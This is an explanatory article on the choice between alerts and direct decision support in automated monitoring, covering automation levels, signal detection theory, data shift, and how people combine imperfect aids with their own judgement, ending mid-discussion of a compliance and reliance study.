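# Alerting versus direct decision support when data are uncertain or changing

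## How does an alerting system differ from one that advises or acts?

Automated monitoring systems check data from sensors or records for signs of trouble. Hospitals use them to watch patients' vital signs, airlines to spot other aircraft on a converging course, banks to catch fraud and factories to catch failing machines. These systems can produce two broad kinds of output. An alert signals that something may be wrong and leaves the diagnosis and response to a person. Direct decision support either recommends a decision or action to a person or carries out the action itself. When the data are clean and conditions are stable, the choice between them is mostly a matter of speed and labour. When the data are noisy or changing, the system will sometimes be wrong, so it matters a good deal whether anyone checks its output before it takes effect.

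In 1951, a committee of the US National Research Council, preparing for a national air traffic control system, listed what people and machines each do better (reprinted in Cummings, 2014, *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*). The committee rated machines higher on speed and consistency, and people higher on judgement and correcting errors. It considered both susceptible to noise in perception, but thought that people coped better with variation. Critics have since objected that the list treats people and machines as substitutes, and so gives engineers an excuse to replace people wherever machines are rated higher. Later researchers have mostly studied how much of a task to automate, and which parts.

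### Four stages from data to action

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the path from data to action into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A machine can do all or part of any stage. For example, a hospital patient with an infection may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction of the whole body. A bedside monitor acquires information by collecting the patient's heart rate, temperature and blood pressure. Software that combines these values into a risk score and pages a nurse because the score is high is analysing the information. If the software also proposes a particular antibiotic and a volume of fluid, it is selecting an action. An infusion pump that then changes its own flow rate is carrying one out.

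Alerts help users acquire and analyze information, while direct decision support selects or executes actions. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, make the same distinction between what they call information automation and decision automation. It matters to them because information automation typically does not rate the possible courses of action and leaves the raw data visible, so the user keeps weighing the options. A user who receives a ranked list or a single best choice may stop doing so, a possibility experimenters have tested by giving people wrong advice.

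The machine can do more or less of the work within each stage. Cummings gives the ten-level scale that most of the field uses. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it ignores the person. The scale originally described decisions, but Parasuraman and colleagues applied it to all four stages.

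*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) illustrates how stages and levels combine in an aid for avoiding collisions between aircraft. At the assessment stage, a low-level aid displays all nearby traffic, while a high-level one displays only the most threatening aircraft. At the decision stage, a low-level aid offers the pilot a choice such as "climb or turn left", while a high-level one just announces "climb". The degree of automation is how much of the path from raw data to action the system carries out, and it rises with a later stage, a higher level, or both. This measure only ranks systems, and it can't rank every pair. For example, it can't rank a display that hides all but one aircraft against one that shows everything and suggests three manoeuvres, because the first has a higher level and the second a later stage.

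The same example shows that alerting also involves decisions. A designer who shows the pilot only one aircraft has already chosen which aircraft the pilot will not see. The argument that information automation keeps the raw data in view holds for a display of all the traffic but is weaker for a filtered one.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on in-service aircraft provides both alerts and direct decision support. It tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will come closest. According to slides from the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2012), TCAS first issues an alert, called a traffic advisory, 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude. If the danger persists, it provides direct decision support through a resolution advisory, which specifies a vertical manoeuvre 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach.

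The FAA's *Air Carrier Operational Approval and Use of TCAS II* (2013) sets different duties for pilots after a traffic advisory and after a resolution advisory. After a traffic advisory, the crew should look for the other aircraft and should not leave their assigned clearance because of the advisory alone. After a resolution advisory, the pilot at the controls should immediately manoeuvre as indicated, unless doing so would endanger the flight or the crew have definitely sighted the aircraft that triggered the advisory and can keep clear of it. A crew that does not respond takes over responsibility for safe separation. The FAA gives reasons for caution here, since the other aircraft may be making a coordinated manoeuvre, the aircraft the crew see may not be the one that triggered the advisory, and the crew can misjudge an encounter by eye. In this procedure the pilot flies the manoeuvre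 manually, disconnecting the autopilot if necessary.

An alert leaves the person with most of the job. They have to notice it, find out whether it is real, work out the cause, choose a response and carry it out, often while busy with something else. With a recommendation, they only have to decide whether to accept it and then carry it out, although deciding properly may take nearly all the diagnostic work that the recommendation was supposed to save. With automatic action, the person supervises. MITRE, a US research organisation, distinguishes systems that act once a person agrees from systems in which the person can only veto. In all these arrangements, somebody must also catch the events that the system missed, without any prompt from it.

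Real products combine the stages in different ways. TCAS I, the simpler version of the aircraft system, gives only proximity warnings (Angle of Attack, *AIM Decoded*), while TCAS II adds the manoeuvres. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe THAAD, a US Army system for intercepting ballistic missiles, in which information gathering, analysis and decision selection are relatively highly automated but a person controls the execution. In medicine, *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) recommends choosing the kind of automation separately for each activity, from data collection to the final action.

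Regulators also use the four-stage model. Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, classifies AI in levels, starting at Level 0, where software gathers and analyses information with no link to decision-making. Level 1 covers assistance to people, and Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA based its classes within this level on the four-stage model. Level 2 covers automatic decisions under human oversight, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. EASA's proposed guidance for Level 3 allows for operations in which the human is remote or absent.

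Some researchers doubt that the stages describe what operators do. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with an earlier critic that models built on human information processing may fit behaviour in complex systems poorly, and that their predictions often don't match real-life observations. Cummings, who uses the levels in teaching engineers, notes that nobody intended them as rigid design criteria. It seems right to use them just as loosely here. The stages show where a system hands over to a person, but they do not by themselves predict how well that person will perform.

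### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Whether a system alerts, advises or acts, it must first distinguish trouble from normal variation. Signal detection theory, which engineers originally developed for radar, describes how well it can do that.

Suppose a plant takes 10,000 readings a day from its pumps. Software combines the vibration, temperature and flow in each reading into one score, which is higher the more the pump resembles pumps that failed in the past. Ten of the readings come from failing pumps, so the base rate, the share of all cases that are real events, is 0.1%. The system reports a fault whenever the score passes a set threshold. It reports 90% of the readings from failing pumps, which is its hit rate, and 2% of the readings from healthy pumps, which is its false-alarm rate. On an average day, it flags nine of the ten readings from failing pumps and about 200 of the 9,990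 from healthy ones.

Neither rate means much alone. A system that flagged every reading would have a perfect hit rate. What the plant wants to know is how far apart the scores of healthy and failing pumps lie, and the usual measure of this is discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". Assume that the scores of healthy pumps form a bell curve and that the scores of failing pumps form another of the same width, further to the right. If 2% of the healthy curve lies above the threshold, the threshold sits 2.05 standard deviations above the healthy average. If 90% of the failing curve lies above it, the threshold sits 1.28 standard deviations below the failing average. The distance between the two averages is the sum:

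d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 1.28 − (−2.05) ≈ 3.3

where z converts a share into standard deviations. A d′ of zero would mean that the score carried no information about faults.

The plant can move the threshold whenever it likes. Doing so leaves d′ alone and exchanges one kind of error for the other.

| Threshold (standard deviations above the healthy average) | Hit rate | Failing readings missed per day | False-alarm rate | False alarms per day |
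|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99% | 0.1 | 15.9% | 1,585 |
| 1.5 | 97% | 0.3 | 6.7% | 667 |
| 2.05 | 90% | 1.0 | 2.0% | 200 |
| 2.5 | 80% | 2.0 | 0.6% | 62 |
| 3.0 | 63% | 3.7 | 0.1% | 13 |

Each further cut in the threshold adds more false alarms per extra failing reading caught. Lowering it from 2.5 to 2.05 catches one more failing reading a day and adds about 140 false alarms. From 2.05 to 1.5, each extra catch adds about 700 false alarms, and from 1.5 to 1.0 it adds close to 4,000. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. With these curves and this base rate, a threshold of 2.05 minimises total harm only if missing a failing reading is about 275 times as harmful as a false alarm. Whoever set the threshold has in effect chosen that ratio, even if nobody at the plant wrote it down. The base rate also affects precision, the share of alerts that are correct, so precision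 cannot be calculated from d′ and the hit rate alone.

All of this applies equally to a system that alerts and to one that acts. The detector's 200 daily errors would cause 200 wasted inspections if it were connected to a buzzer, or 200 needless shutdowns if it were connected to the power supply. A plant that wanted both could set two thresholds on one score, 2.05 for the buzzer and, say, 4 for the shutdown. The higher threshold would stop a healthy pump about once in three days and catch only a quarter of the failing readings. The estimate of one needless shutdown in three days depends heavily on the readings following a bell curve. Real readings often stray further from the average, which would make these shutdowns more frequent. TCAS similarly has an earlier trigger for the traffic advisory than for the manoeuvre.

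### Noise, anomalies and distributional shift

"Uncertain data" can refer to several problems. One is random noise, the scatter in scores when a technician measures the same healthy pump a hundred times. The amount of scatter stays the same from day to day, and d′ already accounts for it. Collecting more data helps. If all the spread in the example came from independent measurement errors, averaging four readings of each pump would halve the spread and double d′, from 3.3 to 6.7.

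An anomaly is a single reading, say one in 10,000, that falls far outside the usual range. An anomaly score of 9 might come from a cracked shaft or from somebody dropping a wrench on the housing. The score alone isn't enough to tell which, but a person can usually find out by inspecting the machine with a torch.

Distributional shift is a difference between the data that engineers built a system on and the data it now receives. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it as any change in the joint probability distribution of inputs and labels, which in the pump example are the readings and the true condition of the pumps. Each reading may look ordinary, and averaging doesn't correct a badly calibrated sensor, because the mean of a thousand of its readings is precise but still wrong. Cummings requires low uncertainty and reliable sensors for automating even routine, well-practised tasks, and a shift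 can remove both after a system has passed its tests.

Shifts come in several kinds, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines them formally by what changes and what stays fixed. Here, X is a reading and Y is the pump's true condition, healthy or failing.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but P(Y given X) stays the same. Suppose the plant wins a large order and runs its pumps at high flow for most of the day. A given combination of flow, temperature and vibration still indicates a fault as often as before. But most readings now come from high-flow conditions, where the engineers had few examples, so the score may be poor there.

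A changed base rate is the reverse case, in which P(Y) changes but P(X given Y) does not. A bad batch of bearings raises the number of failing readings from 10 a day to 100, but the readings from failing pumps look the same as before. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that the literature has half a dozen names for this, including prior probability shift, label shift and target shift. It is the easiest kind of change to correct. *Shift Happens* explains that Bayes' theorem converts the old probabilities into new ones, given the new base rate. The software needs no retraining, but somebody has to know that the base rate has changed. A score of 4 means a probability of failure of about 70% when ten readings a day come from failing pumps, and about 96% when a hundred do.

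The control room sees only that high scores have become more common, which could mean that more pumps are failing or that the pumps are working harder. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, nobody can tell a changed base rate (more failures) from changed inputs (harder-working pumps) by the data alone. The definitions also overlap. If healthy and failing pumps never produced the same reading, a rise in failures would meet both definitions, so *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) adds a condition to the definition of changed inputs to keep the two separate. The practical solution in the plant is to open some pumps and inspect them.

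In the third kind, concept shift, the relation between readings and faults changes. If a contractor replaces the sensor mounts and every vibration reading rises by the same amount, a score of 2.5 that used to be suspicious is now normal. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* points out that simply moving all the data in one direction can produce this kind of shift, and argues that there is no reason to think such cases are rare. The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 began with a comparable change. Ice disturbed the pitot-static system, which measures airspeed, and as Cummings recounts, the pilots received erroneous information and could not cope with the uncertainty. Bayes' theorem cannot readily correct for concept shift, because nobody yet knows how the relation has changed.

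Last, a new kind of fault may appear, giving Y a value that is absent from the old data. Suppose a new cleaning fluid slowly dissolves the pump seals. Flow drops a little, vibration stays low, and the score, which measures resemblance to past failures, stays near the healthy average. The engineers measured their 90% hit rate on worn bearings and bent shafts, so the hit rate for dissolving seals is unknown and could be zero.

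## How much can a person gain from an imperfect alert?

The pump software in the example above worked alone, but in practice a technician who receives an alert can also listen to the pump and feel its housing. The technician is in effect a second imperfect detector, with their own hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′. Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled the machine and the person as two detectors in sequence. The person combines the machine's output with their own observations to make the final decision. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, used this model to calculate the most a person can gain from an aid that outputs only yes or no, and this maximum gain is often small.

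### Two thresholds instead of one

The person's threshold can be written as a likelihood ratio, β, which is how many times more likely evidence of exactly that strength is in a real event than in a harmless case. For a person working alone, the best value is

β = U × (1 − p) / p

where p is the probability of an event and U is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss.

With an aid, the formula stays the same but p changes. An event is more likely after an alert and less likely after silence. If the aid's hit rate is H and its false-alarm rate is F, Bayes' theorem gives the person two thresholds:

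β after an alert = U × (1 − p) / p × F / H

β after silence = U × (1 − p) / p × (1 − F) / (1 − H)

Any useful aid has a higher hit rate than false-alarm rate, so after an alert a person should require less evidence to conclude that a problem exists than they would without the aid, and more when the aid gives no alert.

In Meyer and Kuchar's worked example, the person and the aid each have a d′ of 1, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. Their figures imply that half of all cases are events. On a scale with zero midway between the two bell curves, harmless cases average −0.5, events average 0.5, and the person's threshold is ln(β)/d′, using the person's own d′. Without the aid, the person has a β of 0.5 and should set the threshold at −0.693, which is lenient because misses are worse than false alarms. The aid's threshold is −0.3, so it reports 79% of events and 42% of harmless cases.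 An alert raises the probability of an event from 50% to 65%, so the person's threshold should fall to −1.321. Silence lowers the probability to 27%, so the threshold should rise to 0.313.

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a later experiment, shows how to calculate the pair's performance from these thresholds. The pair's hit rate is the person's hit rate after an alert, weighted by H, plus the person's hit rate after silence, weighted by 1 − H. The false-alarm rate works the same way with F. In the example, the person alone catches 88% of events and raises false alarms on 58% of harmless cases. The aid is no better than the person and is wrong about 42% of harmless cases. With it, the person still catches 88% of events, but their false-alarm rate drops by about a fifth, to 45%, and their d′ rises from 1 to 1.3.

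The base rate and the consequences of errors move both thresholds together. The gap between them, measured in the logarithm of β, depends only on how good the aid is. The gap should be zero if the aid is worthless and infinite if it is perfect, in which case the person should always follow the aid.

### The ceiling on what the pair can achieve

Suppose first that the aid passes on its full score. The best strategy is then to weight each score by the d′ of the detector that produced it and add the two. If their errors are independent, the d′ of the combination is

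√(d′H² + d′A²)

where H now stands for the human and A for the aid. Averaging four independent readings doubled the pump software's d′ for the same reason, since the square root of four is two.

A yes-or-no aid discards most of its score, so the pair cannot reach this figure. Meyer and Kuchar searched by computer for the best result a pair could achieve, varying the aid's threshold and giving the person the ideal pair of thresholds each time. They then fitted an approximation:

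√(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3 d′H d′A)

When both detectors have a d′ of 1, the best pair reaches about 1.3, compared with 1.41 with the full score. If half of the cases are events and both kinds of error are equally serious, accuracy rises from 69% for either detector alone to 74% for the pair. When the person has a d′ of 1 and the aid 0.5, the pair reaches about 1.08. If the aid's d′ is 2 instead, the pair reaches about 2.06, so the person adds less than one percentage point to the aid's accuracy alone. The approximation gives 1.05 and 2.10 for these two unequal pairs. It fails when one detector is more than about 3.3 times as good as the other, because it then gives the pair a lower d′ than the better detector alone. The true ceiling can't be that low, since the person can always copy the aid or ignore it.

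The calculation assumes that:

- the person's evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, which an alert does not change;
- cases are independent of one another over time;
- every decision is a yes or a no;
- the person and the organisation face the same costs;
- those costs do not depend on whether the aid alerted;
- the errors of the person and the aid are independent.

How much a person gains from an alert depends most on whether their errors are independent of the alert's. A technician who watches the same vibration sensor as the software will often be misled by the same readings, and a shift in the data can mislead both. Two detectors that each have a d′ of 1 and share their full scores reach a combined d′ of 1.41 if their errors are independent, but only 1.15 if the errors correlate at 0.5. Meyer and Kuchar say that their own estimates are probably too high for this reason. People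 may also fail to notice the overlap. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists treated an AI system's predictions as independent of their own reading. The radiologists also gave the predictions too little weight, and their average performance did not improve.

The assumption that an alert leaves the person's evidence unchanged can also be wrong in the other direction. Meyer and Kuchar describe an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto (1995) in which people seemed to discriminate differently when an alert was present, perhaps because they looked more carefully. If nobody was going to check a particular pump, the person's unaided d′ for that pump is zero, and all the evidence about it comes from the alert. The ceiling therefore applies best to someone who already examines every case, such as a radiologist or a quality inspector, and less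 well to a technician who looks after hundreds of pumps.

The formulas don't depend on how the aid's output is worded. Suppose one program displays "possible fault" and another displays "shut down this pump", both whenever the same score passes the same threshold. They sort the readings into the same two groups, so they carry the same information about the pump, and the same ceiling applies to alerts and recommendations. If people do better with one, the reason must be attention, workload or how they respond. Meyer and Kuchar note that an aid that doesn't improve detection may still be worth having if it saves effort, and that one that does improve detection may still add to the workload. This result doesn't cover recommendations that pick among several actions, such as the TCAS instruction to climb or descend, because they can carry more information than a yes or no.

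### How trust can make the pair worse than its better member

A person reaches the ceiling only by giving the aid exactly the weight it deserves. Meyer and Kuchar measure trust as the gap between the person's two thresholds divided by the ideal gap. This ratio is zero when the person ignores the aid and very large when they always follow it. The table shows their model's results for the three pairs above, assuming that half of the cases are events, both kinds of error are equally bad, and the aid's threshold is midway between its curves.

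| Person's d′ | Aid's d′ | Pair's d′ if the person ignores the aid | Half the ideal gap | Ideal gap | Twice the ideal gap | Always follows the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.30 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.86 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The danger is trusting a weak aid too much or a strong aid too little. With a weak aid, doubling the ideal gap between thresholds wipes out nearly all of the gain, and tripling it would bring the pair's score below 0.9, worse than the person would do without the aid. With a strong aid, a person who moves their thresholds only half as far as they should brings the pair's score down to 1.86, below the 2 that the aid would score alone. Errors matter much less when the person and the aid are equally good, since the person can halve or double the ideal gap and still keep more than half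 of the gain.

The possible losses in the unequal pairs are much larger than the possible gains. A person with a d′ of 1 who works with an aid with a d′ of 2 can raise the combined d′ to 0.06 above the aid's by using it perfectly, or lower it by 1 by ignoring the aid. If only detection matters, there is little reason to pair a person with a much better aid unless the person can be relied on to trust it.

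### What people do with an aid

People usually move their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", and Meyer and Kuchar trace it through experiments going back to the 1960s, including ones on quality control and military target detection. It also appears when people have an aid. In two studies of a simulated production task, participants gave a red or green warning light more weight when it was more accurate, but still less than its accuracy justified. They also kept responding to the light when it had no connection with the state of the system.

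In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) measured the size of this loss. In three experiments, 113 adults looked at images of blue and orange dots and decided which colour was more common. The true proportions were 52% to 48%, which is hard to judge by eye. In some blocks of trials, participants first saw the answer from an aid with a d′ of 3, and they were told that it was correct 93% of the time. After each trial, they learned whether they had been right.

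The aid raised accuracy from about 84% to about 90% and d′ by 0.54 on average, but anyone who had copied the aid would have scored 93%. Pooling the three experiments, Bartlett and McCarley found that d′ was 0.29 below what participants would have achieved by leaving each decision to the better detector, whether that was the participant or the aid. It was 0.69 below the result of using the ideal two thresholds. Awarding five points for each correct answer and deducting five for each error made no clear difference.

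Bartlett and McCarley also compared several strategies that could explain these results. Deferring to the aid at random on 93% of disagreements came closest to the pooled d′, but it would have made people agree with the aid far more often than the participants did. Two other explanations fitted the detailed data about equally well. Either participants used two thresholds and moved them only about half as far as they should have, or each participant deferred at a fixed rate, with rates spread evenly from never to always. They preferred the first because it implies a consistent habit and agrees with the older work on sluggish beta. It also resembles the half-gap column of the table, in which a person with a stronger aid does worse than the aid alone.

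If people adjust too little, the shortfall should grow as the aid improves, because a better aid calls for a larger adjustment. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested this with 127 participants, in groups that differed in task difficulty and aid reliability. Performance with the aid was below the optimum throughout, and fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is where an aid can help most. The study attributes this to participants not relying more on the aid as it got better or the task got harder. In two classification experiments, Douer and Meyer (2019, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*) similarly found that participants who were poor at the task relied too little on a system that was much better at it, and so influenced the outcome more than they should have.

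One reason may be that people underestimate imperfect aids. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier warehouse simulation in which experimenters told different groups that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. It was always 75% reliable. Participants told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, and those told 90% estimated it more accurately. A common explanation is that people expect automation to be perfect, so they judge it harshly for each error they see.

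Zhang and colleagues asked students to classify shapes as circles or ellipses using suggested answers. Even correct suggestions did not make students process the shapes more efficiently, although the suggestions did help with difficult shapes. When the suggestions were right only half the time, students responded more slowly than they did without them.

These are all laboratory tasks, and many of the participants were students with little at stake. Someone who uses the same aid for years may learn to trust it appropriately, or may stop checking it. Too much trust, called automation bias when it leads people to follow wrong advice, can do as much harm as the underuse in these experiments.

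### Evidence from people working with AI

Studies with more realistic tasks have found a similar shortfall. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

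The combination beat both partners by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. In a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They may be right, but the half-gap column in the table shows the same pattern without that assumption. Someone who always adjusts half as far as they should will gain from a weaker aid, but will do worse with a stronger aid than the aid would do alone.

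Those experiments mostly used older AI systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated review by the same researchers, covers experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images. It reports 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone, or 0.20 worse when outlying experiments were excluded. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers' own final checks covered only 30 papers at each stage. The review also excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so the 2024 analysis remains the closer match for alerting systems.

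Better training might narrow the gap. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and concluded that giving people feedback on outcomes, together with explanations from the AI, was a promising way to improve how people and AI perform together. Feedback alone was not enough in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, where participants received it on every trial. Their aid gave no explanations, so those experiments do not test feedback and explanations together.

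### Graded alerts

A yes-or-no alert looks the same whether the score is barely or far above the threshold. A graded alert, also called a likelihood alert, restores some of the lost information by showing how likely an event is. In principle, an aid with enough grades could bring the pair close to the ceiling for shared scores. For two detectors that each have a d′ of 1, the ceiling would rise from 1.3 to 1.41, or from 74% to 76% accuracy.

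The evidence on whether people benefit from graded alerts is mixed. Bartlett and McCarley list six earlier studies in which people did better with graded alerts than with yes-or-no ones. One used alarms with four levels, from silence to an urgent alarm, and another ranked possible target locations on five levels. Two other studies found no benefit. In their own experiments, Bartlett and McCarley showed some participants the aid's answer and a number for how strong the aid's evidence was. These participants gained 0.48 and 0.58 in d′ over working alone, while those who saw only the answer gained 0.55. The participants who were shown the numbers seem to have ignored them.

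How the aid presented its ratings may be partly to blame. A typical message read "Aid judges: Orange 2.14". If both colours were equally common, a rating of 2.14 meant a 99.8% chance of being right, while a rating of 0.2 meant only about 65%. Participants knew only that higher was better. With the percentages, they could have followed a simple rule, such as accepting high ratings and judging for themselves when the rating was low. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against unexplained scores than against alerts that state a probability. However, the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of showing the AI's confidence, across many kinds of task and display.

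Even a well-presented graded alert would address the smaller of the two losses in these experiments. With ideal use, the full scores would have produced a d′ about 0.31 higher than the yes-or-no answers. Participants lost 0.69 in d′ by using the yes-or-no answers poorly.

### Letting users set the threshold

Designers can also let users set the threshold at which the aid alerts. Users may know things the designer did not, such as that a missed fault would be especially serious this week. In a study by Lehto and colleagues (1998), people who adjusted the threshold themselves did nearly as well as people whose system set it optimally, even though they moved it in the wrong direction in about 30% of their adjustments.

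Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (2010), tested what information helps people choose a threshold. In their first experiment, 72 engineering students ran a simulated production line and decided whether to make or discard each product. Their only evidence about a product was a red or green signal, and they could change the signal's threshold after every ten products. Either 15% or 85% of the products were faulty, and either misses or false alarms carried the larger penalty. All the students knew these figures. One group also saw the hit rate and false-alarm rate for each threshold they considered. Another saw the predictive values, which are the precision of the red signal and the chance that a product with a green signal is sound.

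Students who saw the predictive values lost an average of 8.7 points per product, compared with 9.9 for those who saw the hit and false-alarm rates and 11.8 for those who saw neither. Only the difference between 8.7 and 11.8 was statistically significant. Students who saw the predictive values adjusted almost ideally to the share of faulty products, but no group adjusted properly to the penalties for errors. When the larger penalty switched from one type of error to the other, the logarithm of β should have moved by 1.7, but it moved by less than 0.5 on average.

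These results suggest that a system with an adjustable threshold should display predictive values and help users weigh misses against false alarms. For example, users could enter how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, and the system could calculate the threshold from that number. Predictive values depend on the base rate, so the display is only as accurate as the system's estimate of that rate.

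## Why are most alerts about rare events false, and how do people respond?

About 96% of the pump software's alerts are false, even though it wrongly flags only 2% of healthy readings. Healthy readings outnumber failing ones by 999 to 1, so that 2% produces about 200 false alerts a day, compared with nine correct ones. Technicians who work with such a system soon learn that most alerts are false, and how they respond determines how many of the nine flagged faults they find.

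### Precision and the base rate

Bayes' theorem gives the precision of a system, the share of its alerts that are correct, from the base rate p, the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

For the pumps, the share of alerts that are correct is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.01998), or about 4.3%. At the same hit rate, half of the alerts would be correct if the false-alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.09%, or from 200 false alarms a day to nine. That would take a better detector, with a d′ of 4.4 instead of 3.3. Raising the threshold on the existing detector would reduce hits as well as false alarms.

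| Threshold (standard deviations above the healthy average) | Correct alerts per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9.9 | 1,585 | 0.6% |
| 1.5 | 9.7 | 667 | 1.4% |
| 2.05 | 9.0 | 200 | 4.3% |
| 2.5 | 8.0 | 62 | 11% |
| 3.0 | 6.3 | 13 | 32% |
| 3.28 | 5.2 | 5 | 50% |

To reach 50% precision this way, the plant has to miss nearly half of the failing readings. It could miss fewer with better evidence. If measurement errors are independent, as assumed earlier, averaging two readings of each pump would raise d′ to 4.7. The software could then keep its 90% hit rate with about three false alarms a day, for a precision of 75%.

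Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same reasoning to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a site with a few dozen computers, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. The base rate is therefore 1 in 50,000 records. If the software caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the hit rate to 70% would lower precision only to 58%. Raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would lower precision to about 2%, even with perfect detection. That is only about 100 false alarms a day, but Axelsson expected that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off.

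Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, which would put their precision between about 15% and 0.15%. These included all the anomaly detectors, which flag anything unusual. The best detector that used signatures of known attacks came close to the requirement, but detectors of this type caught far fewer of the attacks that were new to them. Axelsson acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption. He also expected the problem to grow, because faster computers produce more harmless records and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

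### When there are more alerts than anyone can check

Every alert takes time to investigate. Suppose the technicians can examine only 50 of the software's 209 alerts a day. If they pick at random, they find on average 2.2 of the day's 10 failing readings. The plant's hit rate is therefore 22%, even though the software's is 90%.

A more sensitive threshold of 1.5 makes this worse. The software flags 9.7 failing readings instead of 9, but it also raises 667 false alarms, so technicians who pick alerts at random find only 0.7 failing readings on average.

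The order in which people examine alerts therefore matters a great deal. If the technicians start with the highest score and work down, they find 7.6 failing readings in their 50 checks. This is the same as raising the threshold each day until exactly 50 alerts remain, here to about 2.63. To do this, the technicians need each reading's score, not just whether it triggered an alert.

Many systems instead rank alerts by severity, the harm the event would do if it were real. Suppose a quarter of the pumps are critical, a fault in a critical pump does ten times as much harm as a fault in any other, and all pumps fail equally often. The table compares four ways to allocate the 50 checks.

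| Order of checking | Failing readings found per day, out of 10 | Share of possible harm found |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.2 | 22% |
| Critical pumps first, otherwise random | 2.2 | 66% |
| Highest score first | 7.6 | 76% |
| Highest expected harm first (probability of a fault × its harm) | 7.0 | 81% |

Ranking by severity alone finds no more faults than chance, because critical pumps are no more likely to be failing than other pumps. It finds the faults that matter most, but technicians never check the other three quarters of the plant. Combining severity with the score works best. A drawback of a fixed-length list is that it produces 50 checks both on a quiet day and on a day when a hundred readings come from failing pumps.

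### Compliance and reliance

A person can depend on an alerting system in two ways. Compliance means responding when the system alerts, and reliance means assuming nothing is wrong when it is silent. In Joachim Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend on how often alerts are correct (precision), and reliance on how often silence is correct. For the pumps, alerts are correct 4% of the time and silence is correct 99.99% of the time, mostly because pumps rarely fail. Silence lowers the chance of a fault from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,800.

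Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) and Rice and McCarley (2011) found that misses reduced only reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. The results support only half of the prediction that false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance. False alarms may affect people's opinion of the whole system more because they interrupt people and are hard to overlook, while a miss may go unnoticed.

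False alarms can also harm performance more than misses do. In *Separation Management*, a report for the FAA, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) converted the results of many such experiments to a common scale. In a 2007 experiment, students flew a simulated aircraft with an aid that was right 60% of the time. One version caught every event but also flagged 80% of harmless cases. Students using it did more than two standard deviations worse on both measures than students without an aid. Another version never raised a false alarm but missed 80% of events. Students using that version did about one standard deviation worse on one measure and 0.4 standard deviations better on the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. In an earlier experiment with simulated drones, however, aids that were right 64% of the time did similar harm whether they were more prone to false alarms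 or to misses.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, measured compliance and reliance directly. They asked 80 students to sort products, half of them faulty, as sound or faulty by the length of bars on a screen. The students worked first alone and then with a red or green cue, which was right 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the others. Compliance was how far a student's threshold for calling a product faulty fell after a red cue, and reliance was how far it rose after a green one, both compared with working alone.

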